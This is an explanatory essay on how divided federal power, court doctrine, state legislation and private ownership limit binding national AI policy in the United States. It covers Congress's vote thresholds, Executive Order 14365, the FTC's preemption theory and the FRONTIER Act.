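# How divided government authority and private ownership limit binding national AI policy

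## Who has the power to bind whom

Several institutions make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States, and most of them do not answer to one another. Congress passes statutes, the President directs the federal agencies, and courts decide what the statutes allow. The fifty states have their own legislatures and laws. Private companies own most of the laboratories, chips and datacentres that the policy is about. A government that wants a single national policy therefore needs the agreement of people who can refuse.

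A policy is binding when a court or an agency can enforce it against someone who has not agreed to it. A statute that fined AI developers for hiding safety incidents would be binding. A developer's public promise to disclose such incidents is a voluntary commitment that no law requires it to keep, although a regulator may sometimes treat a broken promise as consumer deception. A policy is coherent when the bodies that carry it out pursue the same aims and do not undo each other's work. Binding policies are not always coherent, since fifty state statutes can each be enforceable and still contradict one another. A White House strategy can also be coherent without binding any company.

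In political science, a veto point is a person or body that can block a measure on its own. The American system has many, and people have always disagreed about whether that is a defect. In the 1952 Supreme Court case *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that sweeping presidential powers hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers for the country". People who expect AI to advance faster than the law tend to emphasize the advantages, while those who fear a government with unchecked control over AI tend to emphasize the dangers.

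### Congress and its vote thresholds

Nearly every federal duty on an American company rests on an Act of Congress. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) examined how much the government could do without a new Act. They searched existing statutes for powers to track and license advanced chips and the training and release of the most capable ("frontier") models. They found many partial tools, including export controls, emergency economic powers and consumer-protection law, but their short answer was that these did not add up to a full licensing regime.

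A new statute requires both chambers of Congress to pass the same text. The House of Representatives needs a simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. In the Senate, opponents can delay most bills with a filibuster, which takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end. Certain budget bills are exempt, but Senate rules keep out provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget. If the President vetoes a bill, Congress can override him with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Article II treaties have the highest requirement of any international agreement, the consent of two-thirds of the senators present.

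The Congress that sits from 3 January 2027 will have Democratic majorities in both chambers and will face a Republican President, Donald Trump. A recount in Minnesota gave Democrats their 260th House seat on 3 December, a month after the election of 3 November 2026, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*, and they will control 56 seats in the Senate. Two Louisiana House districts hold runoffs on 12 December, with Republicans the favourites in both.

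| Step | Votes needed if all vote | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Consent to a treaty in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Two Democratic wins in Louisiana would cut the 30 in the table to 28 and leave the other figures unchanged. Some Republican votes may be available, since AI does not divide the parties cleanly. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen House members from both parties had just formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. But four sympathetic Republican senators are much easier to imagine than eleven senators and thirty representatives willing to defeat a President of their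 own party.

Blocking a bill takes far fewer votes than passing one. Forty-one senators can keep a filibuster alive, and 34 senators or 146 representatives can sustain a veto. Republicans will have 44 senators and at least 173 representatives, so they can do either without help. Democrats can likewise stop any bill Trump wants with a simple majority in either chamber. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto", then added that "at some point we'll probably make deals", as NPR reported in *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). By 20 November he was saying he might work with Democrats on healthcare, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

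Deals are most likely on bills that both sides need to pass. NPR pointed to the twelve annual appropriations bills that fund the government. Both sides also need the annual defence bill, and in November 2026 lawmakers were trying to attach limits on chip exports to it. A measure that could not pass alone may pass as part of one of these bills.

Committees can stop a measure well before any of these votes. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat in line to become Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a report by the news site Semafor that Lau and colleagues cited. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the Democratic leadership vote on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has taken no public position on one. Without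 such a panel, a broad AI bill may have to satisfy several committees, each with its own subject and chair.

### What the President can do alone

The Constitution gives the President some powers directly, such as command of the armed forces. Most of his power over the economy is delegated authority, which Congress gives to him or to an agency by statute. He usually exercises it through an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies. An executive order can bind private companies only where the Constitution or a statute authorizes it.

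The leading case on that limit arose during the Korean War. When a dispute between steelworkers and mill owners threatened wartime production, President Harry Truman ordered his government to take control of the mills. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority, as the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* recounts. In his majority opinion, Justice Hugo Black gave weight to Congress's earlier decision not to grant a power to seize plants.

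Courts today rely less on Black's opinion than on Jackson's concurrence, which sorted presidential acts by their relation to the will of Congress. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* sets out his categories:

- When Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, presidential authority is at its maximum.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", where both branches may have some authority and the outcome is uncertain.
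- When the act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can rely only on what the Constitution gives him beyond the reach of Congress.

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI claimed authority under an information-gathering section of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry and national defence. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing powerful models on their training runs, security, safety test results and who held the model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). Republican officials and some technology lobbyists called this a misuse of the statute, but Bullock and colleagues found the published arguments against it legally weak. No court had settled the question when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as a president can do even when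 an order is legally sound.

A presidential order that required a federal licence for every frontier model would be far harder to defend. Congress has passed no statute that clearly grants this power, and the Constitution gives the President no general power to regulate domestic industry. The order would be even harder to defend if Congress had debated licensing and refused it, although courts do not treat every failed bill as a refusal.

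### How courts read the powers of agencies

Federal agencies have only the powers that statutes give them. Statutes authorize the Commerce Department to restrict chip sales and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to pursue deceptive companies. Many of the statutes that empower agencies are old or vague, so what an agency can do depends heavily on who interprets them.

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of the case, courts must now use their own judgment on whether an agency has stayed within its authority, and they may not defer to the agency merely because the statute is ambiguous. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, but an agency can no longer expect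 a court to accept that an unclear phrase covers AI just because that reading is plausible.

The major questions doctrine further limits the most ambitious claims of authority. Courts that apply it ask for "clear congressional authorization" when an agency asserts a power of vast economic or political significance, and they are most suspicious when the agency claims to have found that power in an old statute. The Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down the cancellation of student loans under a statute that let the government "waive or modify" loan terms. AI policy is vulnerable to the doctrine because so many of the available statutes are old. Bullock and colleagues listed a section of the Communications Act of 1934 that authorises the seizure or shutdown of electronic devices, possibly including computers and servers, in a national emergency, though they thought it unlikely to be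 used for AI oversight. A President who used it to close a datacentre would be asking judges to find that power in a 1934 statute.

In 2026 the Court applied this kind of scrutiny to the President. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, lets the President "regulate" imports once he has declared an emergency over a foreign threat. In 2025 Trump used it to impose tariffs on almost every trading partner. On 20 February 2026 the Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the words Trump relied on "cannot bear such weight" (quoted in SCOTUSblog, *Supreme court strikes down tariffs*, 2026).

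The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, summarizes the majority's reasoning in *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). "Regulate" does not ordinarily mean "tax", and the government could not name any other statute in which it does. IEEPA lists "regulate" with eight other verbs, such as "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", none of which refers to raising revenue. The same words also cover exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

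The Court had no majority on the major questions doctrine. Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied it. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way and called the doctrine unnecessary. Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the other two dissenters thought that IEEPA authorised tariffs and that the doctrine should not extend to foreign-affairs statutes. This split matters for AI because much of the government's power over chips and models comes from statutes about foreign trade and foreign threats. It is hard to predict how strictly the Court would read those statutes in an AI case.

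The ruling left the President's other IEEPA powers intact. If he declares the necessary emergency, he can still block or prohibit transactions in which a foreign party has an interest, which could include dealings with a foreign AI company. But he cannot interpret a general verb in the statute as granting a power different in kind from the powers listed around it.

### Who controls the commissions

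A President's control over the executive branch also depends on whether he can dismiss the people who run it. Congress set up dozens of agencies as commissions whose members serve fixed terms, and it allowed the President to remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty. It wanted experts to make decisions with some independence from the White House. This made policy harder to keep coherent, because a commission could pursue aims that the President did not share.

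Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025, alleging no fault and saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, and that the FTC plainly uses that power when it writes rules and sues companies under some 80 statutes. He added that voters can hold a President responsible only for officials the President can remove. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that the decision upset more than a century of practice, going back to the first modern independent agency in 1887.

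The judgment covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says similar protections at other agencies now "appear to be on precarious legal footing". The agencies it names include the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity transmission and so affects how datacentres get power. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection the same day in *Trump v. Cook*.

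The removal ruling, *Slaughter*, gives the President more control over how agencies use their existing powers, which should make federal AI policy more coherent as long as he chooses to direct it. The tariff ruling, however, stops him from expanding those powers by reading statutes broadly. A commission whose members fear dismissal may do as the President wishes and still lose in court because its statute does not authorize the action.

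Congress could respond by taking powers back from the commissions. Both Gorsuch and the dissenters doubted that Congress would have granted those powers so freely without the promise of independence. But Gorsuch also observed that a President would probably veto such a bill, and overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. Congress has an easier check in the confirmation of appointees, which is decided by a simple majority of the Senate. From January 2027, a nominee backed by all 44 Republicans will need six Democrats and the Vice President's tie-breaking vote. Where a statute requires a quorum, the Senate can leave a commission unable to act by refusing to confirm anyone. That would check the President but also leave nobody to enforce the commission's rules.

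### States and the reach of federal law

States can legislate without permission from Congress under their general power to protect health, safety and welfare, and they have used it to pass their own AI laws. They may also act sooner than the federal government. Lau and colleagues counted 30 Democratic governors after the November election, six of them in states that changed hands, and many of the winning candidates had promised action on datacentres or digital surveillance.

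Federal law can override state law through preemption because the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023) distinguished express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer the displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose. An earlier edition, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), divided implied preemption into field and conflict preemption. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to add their own rules; immigration is the usual example. Conflict preemption applies where it is impossible to obey both laws, or where the state law is an obstacle to Congress's goals.

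In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car that had no airbag, because federal safety rules had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems. The statute's express preemption clause did not cover the lawsuit, but the Court still found a conflict because the lawsuit was an obstacle to the federal rules' purpose. Drafters of an AI statute therefore cannot assume that its preemption clause will settle how much state law survives.

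In areas that states have traditionally regulated, courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law, as LegiSource's *Federal Law as Law of the Land* explains. Congress can overcome this presumption with clear language, and it can choose how much state law to displace. A federal ceiling bars states from adding requirements, while a federal floor displaces only weaker state rules. An executive order cannot displace state law unless the Constitution or a statute gives it that force.

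Even when Congress has the power to legislate on a subject, it cannot order state governments to carry out its policy, which lawyers call commandeering. The Supreme Court held in *New York v. United States* (1992) that Congress may not order a state to legislate, and in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that it may not make local police chiefs run background checks on gun buyers. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended the ban to a federal statute that stopped states from legalising sports betting, and added that a preemption clause must regulate private people and companies. A federal law that only forbade states to pass AI laws would therefore invite a challenge, while one that gave developers duties or rights would be easier to defend. Congress can also offer states money in return for cooperation, provided that the conditions are clear and do not coerce states into accepting.

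### What private ownership changes

The companies that train the leading American models include OpenAI and Anthropic, which have private investors, and Google and Meta, which are publicly traded. Nvidia and AMD, also publicly traded, design most of the specialised chips. The largest datacentres belong mainly to technology companies or to firms that rent space to them. The federal government regulates parts of this business and buys from it but does not run it, so under Biden's order officials had to invoke a defence statute to learn who possessed the weights of the most powerful models.

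Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after a personal scandal, and the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the following days. Trump wanted him back. According to Lau and colleagues, he and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, who changed their minds and reinstated Huang by 23 November. Trump had to persuade the board because the decision belonged to it. Export licences have a similar limit, because they permit sales but cannot compel them. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

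When the government does try to compel owners, they can invoke the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. According to Longhouse's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952)*, Justice William Douglas relied on this requirement in the steel case, reasoning that a seizure creates a debt and only Congress can vote the money to pay it. A government that took over a laboratory or a datacentre would also owe compensation. Regulation that leaves the owner in possession seldom counts as a taking. To decide whether it does, courts weigh the owner's loss, the expectations behind the investment and the character of the government's action.

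The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to provide due process, and the Fourteenth requires the same of the states. This generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before it loses property or liberty, though in a real emergency the government may act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The First Amendment's protection of free speech matters most for rules about what a model may produce and what a developer must publish. Governments can sometimes require plain factual disclosures in commercial settings, but courts have not yet settled how far a model's output counts as anyone's protected speech.

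These protections make coercion harder and slower and give owners grounds to sue, but none of them lets a company refuse a valid statute outright. A company has a true veto only where no law compels it and the government needs something only it can provide, such as access to an unreleased model or a promise to delay one.

### Four questions

With power spread this widely, a policy's text is a poor guide to its effect. It is more useful to ask what the government tried to do, whose agreement it needed, where the attempt succeeded or stopped, and what the government did instead.

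The tariff dispute is a small test of who can bind whom. Trump needed statutory authority from Congress to tax imports from most of the world, and he claimed that IEEPA provided it. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs several times but suspended their rulings during the appeals, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court stopped them. Trump then ended the IEEPA tariffs and proclaimed new ones under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a surcharge of at most 15 per cent for up to 150 days to deal with serious balance-of-payments deficits. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the government's own lawyers had earlier told an appeals court that section 122 had no "obvious application" to trade deficits.

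## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can override state AI laws by statute, but it had not done so by early December 2026. The White House and Republican leaders twice tried to attach preemption to larger bills. After both attempts failed, Trump turned to lawsuits, conditions on federal money and agency statements. In 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill that would replace some state rules with federal duties.

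States kept legislating throughout. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), which the Washington privacy group EPIC sent to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in July, reports over 1,200 state AI bills in 2025 and around 1,400 so far in 2026. More than 80 per cent of them did not pass, and most dealt with a limited use of AI, such as deepfakes or chatbots for children.

### Congress rejects a moratorium

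In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, promoted a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Republicans put it in that summer's main budget bill, which opponents could not filibuster. Under later drafts, a state that took a share of $500 million in new broadband funds would have risked its existing broadband grant if it regulated AI. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders in protest on 27 June. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

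Trump tried again on 18 November, when he urged House Republicans to put a ban on state AI rules in the annual defence bill "or pass a separate Bill", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Thirty-six state attorneys general and a coalition of about 300 state policymakers wrote to Congress opposing the ban, and by 3 December Republican leaders had dropped it.

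### What Executive Order 14365 could do

Eight days later, on 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he called on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directed his officials to act against the most onerous state laws until it did. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that month in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) that the order does not preempt any state law and does not claim to. It instructs federal officials, who then need a court, a state or Congress to block or change state laws.

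The order's main tool was an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. A state can keep enforcing a challenged law until a judge orders it to stop, and the judge can do so only on existing legal grounds.

The order suggested challenging state AI laws partly on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Courts read the Constitution's grant of commerce power to Congress as an implied limit on the states, known as the dormant commerce clause. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), however, the Supreme Court held that a state law generally stays within this limit unless it deliberately favours local businesses over outsiders. Supporters of the challenge usually concede that the AI laws do not do this, so they rely instead on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down a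 neutral law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that New York's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, fails this test because it is unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock replied that courts usually leave such policy judgements to legislatures.

The task force can also argue that existing federal regulations preempt a state law. But few federal AI regulations existed for a state law to conflict with, and Bullock expected "slim pickings" until agencies wrote more.

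Federal funding gave the administration more leverage. Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme in 2021, and more than $21 billion of it may be left over for purposes other than building networks. Trump directed the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered onerous and to deny this "non-deployment" money to the states that had them, as far as federal law allowed. He also told all agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants, which make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that the federal government gives state and local governments each year. A state with a disfavoured law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period.

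It is unclear whether these conditions are lawful. Congress set a formula for dividing the broadband money and did not mention AI regulation. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against the Transportation Department's attempt to make states help enforce immigration law in return for transport grants. The court found that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. The broadband conditions would be harder to challenge, because the BEAD statute lets a court overturn the Commerce Department's decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that this standard does not protect a decision the statute never authorised, though Bullock called that a narrow exception.

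Even a lawful condition on federal funding would leave the state law in force. The state would have to choose between keeping the law and receiving the money. California and New York can afford to lose a broadband grant more easily than a small rural state can.

Trump also wanted the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC would need authority from Congress to preempt those laws, but the Communications Act covers telecommunications services, and AI is not one. After *Loper Bright*, the FCC has little room to read the statute creatively. Lawrence Spiwak strongly supports preemption, but after studying the precedents he called an attempt by the FCC "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

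The order contained exemptions for child safety, datacentre infrastructure and states' own use of AI. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that it protected child safety and local control over datacentres. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objected in *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* that the exemptions applied only to the bill that the White House was to propose to Congress, so officials could still sue a state over a child-safety law or withhold its grants. The Center argued that the threat was the order's main point, since a state would have to spend months or years in court even if it won.

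### Colorado and Utah

Colorado was the only state Trump singled out in the order. Its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, required developers and users of certain AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and to keep extensive records of their efforts. Trump claimed that the law might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

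Polis, a Democrat, had criticised the 2024 law since signing it and had even supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it, so the lawsuits do not explain the whole change. They may have sped it up, but they did not settle whether the federal government could have forced it. On 29 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

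In Utah, the White House stopped a bill without going to court. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google salesman, introduced HB 286, which covered developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have required those with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan and, if they ran large chatbots that minors were likely to use, a child-protection plan. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued.

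A Utah House committee approved Fiefia's AI bill, HB 286, without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then ran for the state senate and beat a sitting Republican senator in the June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

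This kind of political pressure probably works best on a state's own allies. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

### The FTC's theory of deception

Trump gave the FTC 90 days to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The deadline passed in March. The FTC (2026) announced a proposed policy statement on 1 July, two days after the Supreme Court upheld Trump's power to dismiss its members. The commission voted 2–0 to seek public comment.

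The FTC argues that AI companies have promised their customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer the technology allows. By this reasoning, a company that secretly steers its model towards some other goal deceives its users and violates Section 5 of the FTC Act, even if it does so to comply with state law. The FTC concludes that a state law requiring such deception conflicts with the FTC Act, and that federal law prevails.

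The FTC does not treat ordinary errors ("hallucinations") as deception, and a company can protect itself by telling users what its model aims to do. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), that disclosure must be prominent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service may not suffice. The FTC used Colorado's AI law as its main example and argued that even the rewritten version raised similar concerns, because a developer might be liable when a customer uses its product to discriminate.

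The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) responded on behalf of 21 attorneys general, including Colorado's. They argued that no model is neutral, because developers choose the training data, tune the answers and block requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. They said nobody calls a model less accurate because of these choices. They also argued that a hiring tool that rejects qualified older applicants is faulty, that correcting it does not deceive the employer who bought it, and that most customers expect a product to comply with the law.

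The attorneys general cited *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), in which the Supreme Court said that an agency may preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it. The FTC concedes that the FTC Act has no preemption clause. Congress knows how to write one, as it did when it barred states from adding their own health rules to cigarette advertising.

The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argued on First Amendment grounds that if the FTC decides which AI outputs are accurate enough, the government is judging speech by its viewpoint. It added that vague standards make it easy for officials to pressure developers informally. EPIC objected that the FTC was threatening companies for obeying valid state laws.

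The FTC's best reply is probably obstacle preemption, which defeated the airbag lawsuit in *Geier*. The agency could argue that a law like Colorado's frustrates the purpose of Section 5, even if a company could technically obey both laws, because it pushes developers to adjust their models in ways that are difficult to disclose fully. But the FTC's proposal weakens that argument by letting companies avoid liability through disclosure. A developer that adjusts its model to prevent discrimination and clearly discloses this would seem to satisfy both laws.

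A policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes. The FTC's theory would have legal effect only if the agency won a case against a company or a court accepted the theory in a dispute over a state law. In late November the statement was still a proposal.

### From the White House framework to the FRONTIER Act

The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026, repeating the call for a minimally burdensome standard. That same day, EPIC dismissed the framework as "light on protection". Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* described this as their third attempt.

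On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which offered states and safety advocates more in exchange. It would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but let them regulate how people use AI. In return, it would have imposed federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model.

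These companies would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that licensed outside auditors would check the companies' compliance every six months, and that each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per day.

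The draft was modelled partly on frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois had already passed. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish their safety protocols. According to Bullock, every major developer already did this. A leaked version of Trump's order attacked SB 53 by name, but the final order did not mention it. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft would also have displaced California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

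Two software trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, and other groups criticised its preemption clause. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court.

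Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses and people that use AI, and protections for minors.

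After the election, Trahan began rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released a summary of the new version, which would set only minimum federal standards and let states keep stricter rules. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cited, the new version would also require more incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text.

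A Democratic House could pass the new version without Obernolte, but any bill not enacted before this Congress ends must be reintroduced in January. In the Senate, the bill would need at least four Republican votes to end a filibuster. It would also need the signature of Trump, who has spent more than a year trying to weaken the state laws that a federal floor would protect.

### An audit law under a ceiling and a floor

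Suppose that one state requires frontier developers to pass an outside audit every year, a second state has no audit law, and Congress requires an audit every two years. If a single audit can satisfy both governments, the law would require the following number of audits over four years from a developer active in each state:

| Federal law | State with annual audits | State with no audit law |
|---|---|---|
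| Ceiling | 2 | 2 |
| Floor | 4 | 2 |
| None | 4 | 0 |

Under the ceiling, the first state can no longer enforce its two extra audits. Under the floor, it can require all four, and the second state's residents get two audits that their own legislature never required. With no federal law, the first state's rule stands and the second state has none. Executive Order 14365 does not change this last outcome. The Justice Department could sue the first state, but the developer would still have to arrange annual audits unless a court blocked the law.

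A developer usually sells the same model in different states, so if federal law sets only a minimum, the strictest state can set the standard for the whole country. For this reason, Trahan's rewrite worries the industry and attracts defenders of state laws.

A federal floor also requires someone to decide which law is stricter, which is not always obvious. A state might require an annual audit but let the developer choose the auditor, while federal law might require an audit only every two years, but by a licensed auditor with full access to company records. Courts would have to decide unless Congress named someone else.

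A federal ceiling can also be set higher than a state's own requirements. The June draft would have required audits every six months, or eight in four years, twice as many as the state in this example requires. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft's ceiling would prevent states from responding to a danger that Congress had not foreseen.

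### Whether one rule would be better

One argument for a single federal rule is the cost of complying with many state laws. The White House described these laws as an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" in *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that a patchwork helps the largest technology companies because they can afford to comply with it (transcript in Lima-Strong, *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*, 2026).

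Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, said at a debate in Washington on 1 December that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but also restrict the personal information they can use to do so. States may also define AI products differently, and a small company might leave a state rather than work out what its law requires. Keith (2026) reported the exchange in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

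In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue. Wagener reasoned that businesses would adopt AI faster under one national rule, and that faster adoption would increase tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast noted that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

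More than nine-tenths of the savings therefore depend on the assumption that state laws slow adoption significantly, which CCIA would need to prove. The estimate also measures the effect on the federal budget, not what companies spend on compliance. By CCIA's own count, states enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, so the patchwork of state laws looks smaller than the number of bills suggests.

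The small-business argument is strongest against laws like Colorado's original act, which covered companies that used AI for important decisions even if they hadn't built it. The argument is much weaker against laws on frontier models, because few small companies can train a model with 10^26 operations, and Utah's bill applied its heaviest duties only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

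Defenders of state laws reply that the alternative so far has been no law. EPIC noted that major AI companies made voluntary safety commitments in 2023 and argued that all of them fell short. It also noted that California is among the states with the most AI laws and is still home to most of the country's AI companies. This shows that companies can operate under those laws, but many settled in California before it passed any, so their presence is weak evidence about whether new rules would drive a start-up elsewhere.

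State lawmakers also say they can correct their mistakes faster than Congress can. Colorado replaced its law within two years, while the June draft would have frozen state rules on AI development for three. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI" at the December debate.

The two sides in the argument over a patchwork of state laws partly agree on frontier models. Fiefia wants states to handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety but thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, would accept a common federal standard if Congress matched the strongest state protections. Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake" was not the aim. They still disagree about what states may do if the federal standard proves too weak.

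### Which committee writes the law

The Great American AI Act could have gone to as many as eight House committees because it covered topics from frontier safety to teacher training. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it was split into 11 bills to avoid this. The bills that went to the Science Committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles consumer protection and communications. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a recombined package in December.

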